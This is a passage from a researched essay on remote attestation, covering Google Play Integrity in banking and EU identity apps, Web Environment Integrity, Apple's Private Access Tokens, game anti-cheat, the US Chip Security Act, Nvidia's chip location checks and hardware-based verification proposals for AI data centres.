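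The list of refusals grew during 2026. Volkswagen owners complained that the company's app no longer worked on GrapheneOS, and support staff replied that the app relied on "certified Android standards", according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). In the Netherlands, ASN Bank's app still opened and showed customers their accounts, but from mid-October it intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment system. The bank had announced nothing by 8 November, so the anoni.net community's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) relied on users' reports.

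Google Wallet does not allow contactless payments on GrapheneOS. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reported that people in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America could use other apps. The problem was worst in North America, where about 35 percent of GrapheneOS users live. Google's refusal is either a nuisance or leaves people unable to pay by phone, depending on how many companies compete to provide phone payments in their country.

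### Europe's identity and age-check apps

People can switch banks more easily than they can avoid dealing with their government. In February 2025, users asked the developers of the European Union's digital identity wallet to remove Play Integrity from its Android app because the check kept them from their official documents. That July, the EU's age-verification app, which is meant to let people prove they are old enough for a website without giving their name or date of birth, drew the same complaint. According to Biometric Update, the app's developer, Scytales, replied that its integrity checks would not depend on Google or Apple.

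The dispute continued a year later. When a user objected to tying the age app to particular hardware, one of its maintainers answered that this was "a requirement of this project, not an implementation detail we can simply drop". Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) explains that the app has to keep its keys in protected hardware to stop people from copying a proof of age onto other phones. This does not require Google to approve the operating system, and the project lets whoever runs the app in each country decide whether to use Play Integrity.

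So the project's rules would permit an age check that works on GrapheneOS, but a country that wants a quick solution will find Google's and Apple's checks easiest. Apps also need to get onto a second list, the European Commission's register of compliant apps, because the bodies that issue proofs of age should deal only with apps on it. Anyone can read the app's source code and build a changed version, but that version may never receive a proof. In 2002, Anderson predicted much the same for certified versions of Linux.

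Much of the European criticism concerns who controls the check. Danny Lämmerhirt of Waag, a Dutch research institute, warned that such digital ID wallets make society dependent on private companies. Holwerda (2026), who quotes him in *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple*, adds that the companies are American. German officials raised the same worry about Windows 8 in 2013. Those officials could have bought PCs without a TPM, but governments that want their apps on ordinary phones have only two large suppliers to choose from.

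### Google's proposal for the web

In 2023 Google tried to bring attestation to browsers. *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023) described a way for a website to request a signed token about a visitor's device. An attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, would check whether the device was genuine, and the token would contain the result and identify the browser. In its *Intent to Prototype*, Google planned to begin with Chrome on phones and with WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages.

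The engineers wanted to help websites detect automated visitors, fake reviews, fraudulent ad clicks and cheating in games. They also hoped to stop a kind of phishing in which a fake site passes the victim's password and one-time code to the real one. EFF's *WEI?* accepted that there was some truth in this, but compared the proposal to handcuffing every shopper to reduce theft. Most of the gains would go to websites, and users would benefit only if the websites passed them on.

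Schoen had warned in 2003 that websites would use attestation to shut out browsers they disliked, and Google's engineers saw the danger too. As a remedy, they suggested that Chrome should sometimes withhold the token at random, perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the time. Suppose 90 of every 100 visitors have a device that can supply a token, and Chrome withholds it from 10 percent of them:

- 81 visitors supply a token.
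- 9 visitors have approved devices, but Chrome withholds the token.
- 10 visitors have no token to supply.

Under this plan, a website that insisted on a token would lose 19 visitors instead of 10, and nearly half of those 19 would have ordinary devices. A missing report would therefore be ambiguous, much as Schoen's Owner Override would have made a good report ambiguous. This answers the objection that refusing to send a report gives the owner away.

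The EFF doubted that withholding tokens from a percentage of approved devices would work. Some websites would accept losing those visitors, and others would tell them to reset their browsers until the token went through. If each reset gave a fresh 10 percent chance of failure, two resets would leave only one approved device in a thousand without a token. Google would also choose the percentage, and its advertising business would gain from a low one because it could charge more for verified clicks.

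Mozilla and Brave, which make competing browsers, also objected. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* compared the proposal to the history of the Bell telephone system, which for decades stopped Americans from connecting other companies' equipment to its lines. The EFF thought attestation might be acceptable in some settings, such as when makers of voting machines check their own machines, but said it had no place on an open platform such as the web.

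Google dropped the plan in November 2023, about six months after announcing it. Google (2023) said it had heard the feedback, and offered a much narrower tool for companies whose videos or music play inside Android apps. At the time, Google had no plans to extend the tool beyond such apps.

Attestation returned to the web in a different form in 2026, when Google's reCAPTCHA, which many websites use to tell people from bots, began asking some visitors to scan a QR code with a phone. On Android, the phone needs Google Play services, which systems without Google's apps normally lack, as heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* explained. People on PCs also need an approved phone to pass the check. Writing for the EFF, Doctorow (2026) attacked the check in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* as a way to let companies block independent versions of Android. That overstates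 its current effect, because Google calls the check experimental and still lets people solve a visual or audio puzzle instead. Visitors will be worse off only if the puzzles disappear or become much harder.

### Apple's quieter version

Apple had brought attestation to the web a year before Google proposed it, and far fewer people protested. In June 2022 it announced Private Access Tokens, which let owners of recent iPhones and Macs skip some of the puzzles that websites use against bots. When a website asks for a token, the device creates a random number, disguises it and sends it to Apple. Apple checks that the device is genuine and has not made too many requests, then has another company, such as Cloudflare, sign the disguised number. The device removes the disguise and gives the website the signed number.

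Small numbers show how the disguise works. Let the signing company's public key consist of 33 and the exponent 3, with 7 as its secret exponent:

1. The device picks 5 as its number and 2 as the disguise. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and sends 7.
2. The company signs by raising 7 to the power of 7, which leaves a remainder of 28.
3. The device divides 28 by 2 and gives the website 5 and the signature 14.
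4. The website checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5.

The signing company has seen 7 and 28, and the website has seen 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they cannot match the two pairs, because a different disguise could have connected the same 5 to almost any other request. Apple does not learn which website the person is visiting, and the website learns only that Apple has vouched for some device.

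This is better for privacy than a token that identifies the browser, but privacy probably does not explain why Apple's tokens drew so little protest, and market share explains more. Few of the complaints about Google's plan were about tracking, and Apple's tokens make it no easier than Google's for people to disguise their software. Most web users do not use Apple's browser, so a website that accepted only Apple's tokens would lose most of its audience. Chrome, by contrast, had a majority of the world's browser users, and Google also sold the advertisements that its tokens would have protected.

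Apple's users also got a noticeable benefit, fewer puzzles, and anyone without a token could solve the puzzles as before. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the EFF condemned Google's QR code even though it also leaves the puzzles available. It may have mattered that Apple announced a finished feature, while Google published a proposal and invited comments, which gave opponents time to organise.

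GrapheneOS thinks people were wrong to see Apple's tokens as harmless. In a statement quoted in *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026), it argues that the two companies are gradually persuading more services to rely on such checks, which will shut out rival hardware and operating systems. But developers have reasons to welcome the checks. Simon Støvring, an app developer whom Tsai also quotes, was pleased that Apple's app attestation was coming to the Mac because it would protect the servers behind some of his features.

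### Proving that a player is not cheating

Schoen conceded that his Owner Override would ruin attestation as a defence against cheating in PC games. Preventing such cheating is now the most visible use of remote attestation on PCs. Activision's Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, released in November 2025, requires TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot. Battlefield 6, its main rival that season, also requires Secure Boot, according to OC3D's *Call of Duty*.

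Many games check a PC's security settings with software running on that PC, and a cheater can alter the software to report that everything is fine. Activision instead uses a Microsoft server to verify the settings, according to its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025). Microsoft, which owns Activision, wants other games to do the same. *Microsoft expands anti-cheat beyond Secure Boot with Remote Attestation for online verification* (Kicevski, 2025) describes a plan to combine attestation with the TPM, Secure Boot and firmware updates.

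Activision first introduced the stricter check for ranked matches, then extended it in June 2026. Players whose PCs fail can now use only one playlist in Black Ops 7 and a casual mode in Warzone, the free game in the series. They cannot play with console players or anyone whose PC has passed. If one member of a group fails, the whole group fails, so players have a reason to press their friends to comply. Anderson had expected similar pressure from colleagues who sent protected documents.

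Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) also admitted that some PCs fail attestation because of faulty hardware or firmware. For instance, certain versions of AMD's TPM software can cause an error that the owner has to fix by updating the firmware. Activision passes reports of such faults to manufacturers but cannot repair them itself. An honest player can therefore lose access to most of the game because of a fault that only the manufacturer can fix.

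Players seem to have put up with these requirements. Activision called the group that had not passed "small", and TechSpot wrote in 2025 that most players had come to accept anti-cheat software with deep access to Windows, though it remained contentious. Neither is strong evidence. Activision gave no number, and its group excludes people who stopped playing or never bought the game. It also excludes people who use Linux, including on the Steam Deck, a popular handheld PC, because the requirements effectively limit both games to Windows. But there was no boycott on the scale of the Pentium III protest, and Activision probably would not have tightened the rule if large numbers of paying customers had left.

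The checks have not ended cheating. Techopedia reported that people claimed in 2026 to have bypassed Activision's protections, and that the company replied that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. On phones, Google warns developers that abusers collect genuine verdicts from real devices and use them for bots, so it lets apps see how many verdicts a device has requested in the past hour. Such evasion does less harm than copying a film, because one cheater who gets through does not let in everyone else. A check can therefore still be worthwhile if it makes cheating slower and more expensive.

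### Why people reacted so differently

| Case | Visibility | Benefit to the user | Market power | If the user refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity in bank apps | Low, except to people it turns away | Less fraud, mostly indirect | High, since most Android phones outside China have Google's certification | Depends on the bank and the country |
| Web Environment Integrity | High, and before launch | Small and indirect | High, because of Chrome | A website could have shut the user out |
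| Private Access Tokens | Very low | Fewer puzzles | Low on the web as a whole | The user solves a puzzle |
| Call of Duty | High, since some players must change settings | Fewer cheaters | High within the game | Two casual modes, or a console |

Attestation can be visible to users without provoking strong opposition. Activision told players what it was doing and made some of them change their PC's firmware settings, yet it met less resistance than Google did with a browser feature that nobody had used. Honest players accept being checked because they want other players checked too. Someone paying a bill gets no similar benefit from having their phone examined. Players who object can also give up a game more easily than they could give up a bank account.

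Google's two projects are a closer comparison, because the company offered websites much the same service that it was already marketing to app developers as a defence against fraud. It withdrew the web version, Web Environment Integrity, but expanded the app version. No website depended on Web Environment Integrity in 2023, so dropping it did Google little harm, and its opponents included browser makers with influence over web standards. Banks were already using the app services, SafetyNet and Play Integrity, and the customers they turned away were a small minority.

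In 2003 Anderson feared something close to this, but he expected it on PCs, from a different company, and by 2008. Most customers' phones pass the check without their owners noticing, and the few customers whose phones fail have little bargaining power unless another bank wants their business.

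## Location checks on AI chips: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's dispute with China

The AI-chip proposal closest to becoming American law concerns which country a chip is in. That is simpler than what a bank checks on a customer's phone, which is the software it is running. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, may not sell its most advanced ones to China, but it can sell them to a cloud company in Malaysia or Singapore, and a dishonest buyer there can ship the servers on to China.

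In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. But by 3 December he had acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

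### Distance from delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. The check needs a landmark server, a computer whose position the verifier already knows:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves it, and sends back the signature.
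3. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and converts the time into a maximum distance.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the message and reply have travelled at most 3,000 km in total, and the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. In practice, the signal travels through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its full speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. If the chip and the network equipment used up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the cable between the chip and the server is at most 600 km long. The straight-line distance is usually shorter, because cables seldom run straight.

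With a landmark in Singapore, the cautious figure of 1,500 km is enough to rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. With one in Hanoi, roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within about one millisecond to rule China out. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart but not to identify a specific warehouse.

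An owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply may mean only that the network was busy. The relay attack that Schoen found against his own Owner Override also fails here. A smuggler who has moved a chip to Shenzhen could leave a computer in Singapore to answer for it, but that computer does not have the chip's key. It would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal that the chip had moved.

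Someone who extracted the key could defeat the check, since a computer in Singapore could then sign for a chip anywhere. An easier way is to keep the smuggled chip offline, where it still works but never responds to the check. The check can therefore expose the company that bought a smuggled chip, but it can't stop the chip from working. If a cloud company has 10,000 chips and only 9,800 respond, an export-control office knows which 200 to ask about. Some will be broken or in storage, but a company that cannot show that it still has the rest will find it harder to buy more.

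### What the bill would require

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department, which runs American export controls, require some such safeguard on advanced AI chips sold abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga, its lead sponsor in the House, offered a full text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. That text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), lets Commerce choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

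- regular audits or stock-takes where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by signal delay, using software or firmware
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The "attestations" in the amendment's second option are statements by a company, which has to show that it keeps the chips under its own secure control. They are unrelated to remote attestation, in which the chip makes the statement. Commerce could satisfy the whole requirement with audits and paperwork, and could set different rules for different regions and companies.

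The first version of the bill worried PC gamers because American export controls also apply to Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090. The June text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, so it excludes gaming cards. It also excludes ordinary processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States.

The Chip Security Act applies to exports to every foreign country, including chips that the US government has licensed for sale to China. A Chinese company that legally bought an H200, an older Nvidia chip that the United States allows into China case by case, would presumably have to accept inspectors, supervision by an approved company or regular messages to a trusted server.

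Commerce would have to meet these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and require a mechanism on exported products |
| 2 years, then every year for three more | Assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms |

Commerce could order stronger mechanisms up to two years after each assessment, so the last might come seven years after the law. Rehman thinks this is far too slow and assumes that chip industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. They have grown since May 2025, when the bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress gave Commerce 180 days. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August gave it a year. Both versions required location verification, which is now only one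 option.

Rehman also objects that the bill's audits are "periodic", because a company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by arriving at random or at very short notice. Signal-delay checks have an advantage here, because a server can send its random number at any hour and must receive an answer within milliseconds.

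The June text gives Commerce two more ways to avoid requiring the mechanisms. Commerce must require them only to the extent that its own report to Congress recommends them. It can also waive any requirement if it finds that the requirement would burden American competitiveness too heavily, that the mechanisms conflict with national security, and that its other powers cannot deal with competition from foreign chips.

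The amendment only weakly limits the disabling of chips, because it does not ban kill switches. It provides that nothing in the section may "be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) A court might read the clause as a limit on the powers that the section grants, but another clause preserves all of Commerce's existing enforcement powers, and the later assessments have to consider methods for preventing "unauthorized use". Similar wording protects buyers from location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

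Whichever mechanism it chose, Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and could require anyone who designs, sells or guards the chips to supply this information.

### From committee to the defence bill

Accounts of the committee vote conflict. Bloomberg Government reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 by voice vote, in which members' votes are not counted. But Congress Docket reproduces the official result, a recorded vote of 42 to 0 on a version that replaced the original text. Huizenga gave the same figure in *UNANIMOUS*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) confirms the date. The recorded vote is almost certainly right, though the committee may have taken a voice vote first.

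Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In mid-July the managers of the Senate's version planned to include it and two other bills on chip exports to China, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). But the Senate had just failed, by 50 votes to 46, to open debate on the defence bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Huizenga's amendment apparently never reached the House floor either, because the one under his name in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* is about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain.

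Negotiators from the two chambers revived all three bills that autumn. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported them publicly for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the provisions of the June version could still change.

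### Whether the checks would work

FDD Action (2026) lists four Republicans and four Democrats as the bill's original sponsors in the House. The sponsors argue that export controls achieve little if nobody knows where the chips go after delivery. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, called the bill a way to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan.

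The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately disagreed. He said that when he discussed the technical details with its representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but they never put it in writing (summarised in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions.

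Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but Nvidia's conduct supports his account. The company was already offering software that estimated a chip's location, and later that month it decided to require some customers to use it. The association's phrase is also hard to defend as a description of a bill that lets Commerce choose audits instead. It was fair to call the checks untested, though, since no one had tried them at scale against smugglers who knew about them. Nvidia may have told Foster only that it could build the checks.

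Start-ups such as Lucid Computing also have money at stake, because they sell location verification for AI chips and a law requiring it would bring them customers. Their confidence in the technology therefore warrants as much skepticism as the chip makers' doubts.

Another objection, made in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, is that a required location function would give attackers a new way into the chips and the systems that depend on them. Any program that answers outside messages can have flaws, and a data centre that deliberately keeps its machines off the internet would have to open a connection. The added risk depends on the design. A small program that only signs a random number gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that can change a chip's settings.

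The civil-liberties groups that fought the Pentium III serial number and Palladium have played little visible part in this dispute. They have less reason to get involved because the bill no longer covers home PCs and does not apply to chips in the United States. The location checks would mostly affect foreign companies.

### China summons Nvidia

China's government objected before any of this was law. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market with reduced computing power to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The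 regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 could do either.

Nvidia denied it at once, and on 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer response titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He was responding as much to some American commentators and politicians, who were calling for kill switches in AI chips, as to the Chinese government. He argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any secret means of control, and cited the Clipper chip as an example of a government making this mistake. He also rejected a comparison with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, saying those are optional software that the user controls.

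The comparison with Clipper fits a kill switch well but a location check poorly. With a kill switch, as with Clipper's escrowed keys, an outside party would have to hold a secret, and a thief who obtained it could stop thousands of chips. For a location check, the verifier needs only the chip's public key, which is useless to a thief. A successful check reveals roughly where the chip is and nothing about the work it is doing.

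It is unclear how far the Chinese regulator believed its accusation. Two weeks earlier, the US government had said it would let Nvidia resume the H20 sales it had stopped in April. China wanted its companies to buy chips from domestic makers such as Huawei, and a security scare helped with that whether or not the accusation was true. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told some of its suppliers to stop work on it. China had earlier responded to the foreign-designed TPM by developing a module that used Chinese algorithms.

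The suspicion had some basis, however. That same August, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers with AI chips. The trackers were separate from the chips and revealed only where the shipments went, but Chinese buyers who read the report had little reason to trust assurances about what else might be inside.

A year later, China objected on different grounds. When the Senate planned to add the three bills to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. The statement, as quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), was about trade and did not mention back doors. This is some evidence that location checks were never China's main grievance. The other two bills would restrict sales of chips and of the machines that make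 them, which would hurt China far more than Washington being able to locate chips that China was not supposed to have.

### From optional software to a condition of sale

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could choose to install. It collects data on power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is, and shows this data to the customer on a website that Nvidia runs. Nvidia said the software could read the data but could not change how a chip worked, and repeated that its chips had no kill switches. Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

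Such a tool mainly helps the chips' owner with maintenance. A company with 50,000 chips in six countries, for example, wants to know which are overheating. But cloud companies rent their chips to customers, who may see the tool differently. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, therefore advised these customers on what to clarify about the data.

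On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. Nvidia now described the software as a secure way to verify the location and identity of its products for American export controls, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). More than 100,000 chips were already using it. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the location estimate combines signal delay with other data from the servers. Nvidia gave no starting date and said it would also keep inspecting customers' sites.

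Nvidia was under great pressure at the time, with Huang about to testify to the Senate. A voluntary programme might also persuade Congress to ask for less. Whatever the motive, Nvidia changed the software from a free maintenance tool into an instrument of export control in less than a year, without altering any chips or needing a new law.

This is clearly scope expansion, and it weakens Reber's distinction between hardware back doors and software that the user controls. A neocloud may still control whether the software runs, but perhaps not whether Nvidia keeps supplying the company. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Critics of trusted computing had feared that PC owners would face the same kind of pressure.

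### Location, use and control

An outsider could have three different powers over an AI chip in somebody else's data centre:

| Power | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Check where the chip is | One of several options | Yes, approximately |
| See how much the chip is doing | Not required | Yes |
| Stop the chip from working | Not required, but not clearly banned | No, according to Nvidia |

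The bill's drafters carefully separated location checks from remote shutdown, but China's regulator treated a demand for tracking in Congress as a reason to suspect remote shutdown in a chip that was already on sale. Reber listed kill switches and spyware separately in his title but argued against them together, and he cared most about whether the customer had agreed. By that test, a compulsory location check is worse than a voluntary report on everything the chip does, even though the report reveals much more.

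Buyers are harder to judge, because few have spoken publicly. Richard Rudometkin sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia for International Computer Concepts, an American company. He told Martin that the new American export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he did not object to Fleet Intelligence, and said that if promising to install it helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He is only one seller, he has an interest in faster approvals, and he does not have to run the software on his own chips. Still, his reaction resembles that of the Call of Duty players, who accepted a check in return for something they wanted. Under the June text, buyers could get a similar exchange, because Commerce must consider looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. A Chinese buyer has much less to gain and more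 to fear from the government that would receive the reports.

People who fear that one power will lead to another can cite Foster, who told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Under that bill, an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. That would be enforcement, and if Washington could refuse to renew the licence, it would come close to a kill switch. This is one congressman's plan and not part of the Chip Security Act that 42 members voted for. But a foreign company that buys chips in 2026 will probably use them for several years, and has to consider what Congress might add in that time.

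## Attestation proposals for AI data centres and how they meet the old objections

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is being used for. Governments that want to limit dangerous AI training, or to agree on limits with a rival, would also need to know what software the chips run and how much computation goes into each model. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out, using much the same measurements, signatures and protected keys as a TPM. Most of the objections that critics raised against the TPM also apply to these designs, though some are stronger and others weaker for a data centre than for a home PC.

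### Reports from a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that keeps its contents secret from the rest of the machine and the people who run it. Cloud companies sell this as "confidential computing". A hospital can process patients' records on a rented server without letting the cloud company read them. The hospital's software usually runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and hashes the software that the virtual machine starts with, much as a PC measures its start-up.

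Large AI models need several chips at once, and in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work across several chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips now support this, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The server encrypts the links between its chips, and a verifier can check a report from the main processor together with one from the AI chips.

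Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that one of its data centres runs only an approved model. The regulator could check this roughly as Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests:

1. The regulator reviews the software that runs the model. This software logs each job and how much computation it used, but not what the customer typed.
2. The regulator sends each server a fresh random number.
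3. The server returns a signed report containing that number and the hash of the software it started.
4. The regulator compares the hash with that of the reviewed software, and follows the certificates back to the manufacturers, such as Intel and Nvidia.

Each chip holds a secret key that the manufacturer certifies and the AI company cannot read. The company can still refuse to send a report. It can also run different software, which a trusted execution environment does not prevent, although it makes records hard to fake (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). A server that has just sent a perfect report might also be running a second virtual machine that trains a forbidden model, and the first virtual machine could not detect it.

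A company could hide a large computation by diverting a small share of its chips. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and its owner diverts 1 percent of them. The hidden job then runs at 10^17 operations a second and takes about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The regulator therefore has to account for all the chips' time, for instance by comparing the logs with the building's power use, or by repeating randomly chosen jobs to check whether they take as much computation as the company declared. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that these chips also cannot be relied on to resist someone who opens the server, so the regulator has to judge the building's security separately.

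### A chip that needs a licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how existing chips could require a licence, as Foster's planned bill would demand, with a change only to their firmware. The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip handles it like this:

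1. When it starts, the chip checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware.
2. It looks for a licence that names this chip and has a higher serial number than any it has used before.
3. It checks the regulator's signature on the licence, using a public key stored in the firmware.
4. It records the serial number and counts down the cycles as it works.
5. When the count reaches zero, it stops until it gets another licence.

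The chip does not have to contact anyone, since the regulator can send licences by e-mail and the data centre can stay off the internet. But Petrie would also have the chip attest to the regulator that it has used up its old licences, so that owners cannot stockpile them, and that it can no longer run older firmware that lacks the restriction. The regulator holds the key that signs licences, and the manufacturer holds the key that signs firmware. The owner may refuse to apply for a licence, but the chip will not run without one.

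The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supports research into licensing. Its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will. This is true while a licence lasts, but a regulator that licenses a week's work at a time can stop every chip within about a week by issuing no new licences. Some advocates of AI treaties want a more direct power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements, of which four include kill switches and three include offline licensing.

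### Rules that several governments agree on

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, can either report on how an AI chip is used or restrict its use. Petrie and colleagues would put a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, in a sealed enclosure, where it could monitor all the data going in and out. It would sign a receipt for each workload, and the processors could combine their receipts into a claim that reveals less. For instance, if three chips put 2, 3 and 4 × 10^20 operations into a model, the final certificate might state only that the model took less than 10^21. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and might also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

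The owner could show the certificates to a customer, a regulator or another government. As with a TPM, the owner would not be able to read the signing key. The keys that approve changes to the rules are more important. The owner alone might hold them, or a change might need the signatures of several governments. If a flexHEG only verifies, the owner can run anything and can refuse to report. A flexHEG that enforces rules blocks work that breaks them, and it might also stop the chip unless the owner installs an update every three months, say. Whoever approves the updates would then have much the same power as a regulator who issues licences.

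None of these proposals will be ready soon. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs in large data centres by 2027. But they estimated that chips with a built-in version would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace the others in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer started work. Replacing each server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor would be quicker. In April 2026 Ansari judged that flexHEGs, hardware-enforced licences and workload reports from trusted execution environments all still needed research and development. Ansari considered it speculative to require several parties' cryptographic approval for training runs, because nobody had built a prototype.

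### When the AI provider has to prove something

Some companies already use attestation in the opposite direction, to show their own users what software their servers are running. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the hash of each version of the server software in a public log and lets outside researchers examine the software. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only a server running software from the log can read it. A provider that declines to attest therefore receives no data. Google, WhatsApp and a company called Tinfoil have built similar services.

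Here Apple owns the computer, and its users are the ones who need protection. An Owner Override would let Apple tell users that its servers delete their requests while running software that keeps them. A server that processes people's private messages seems an even better case for attestation than the EFF's example of voting machines, because the weaker party asks for the report and the stronger one has to supply it.

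Users still have to trust whoever certifies the chips' keys, and in 2024 that was Apple itself. They also depend on the measurement covering everything that affects how the software behaves. The security company Trail of Bits stressed this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's design. An operator who can change a setting that the hash does not cover can alter the server's behaviour without changing the report.

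Gloria Z suggests that regulators could build on these services, because a phone checks a server in almost the same way an auditor would. The companies would then pay for much of the engineering, since privacy helps them attract customers. Auditors could also use the method to check that a government was not misusing AI for surveillance. But a treaty inspector has to account for every chip in the building, while a phone checks only the server that handles its request. A company also gains little by protecting its service against a government that owns the data centre and can put pressure on the chip maker.

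### The conflict with Owner Override

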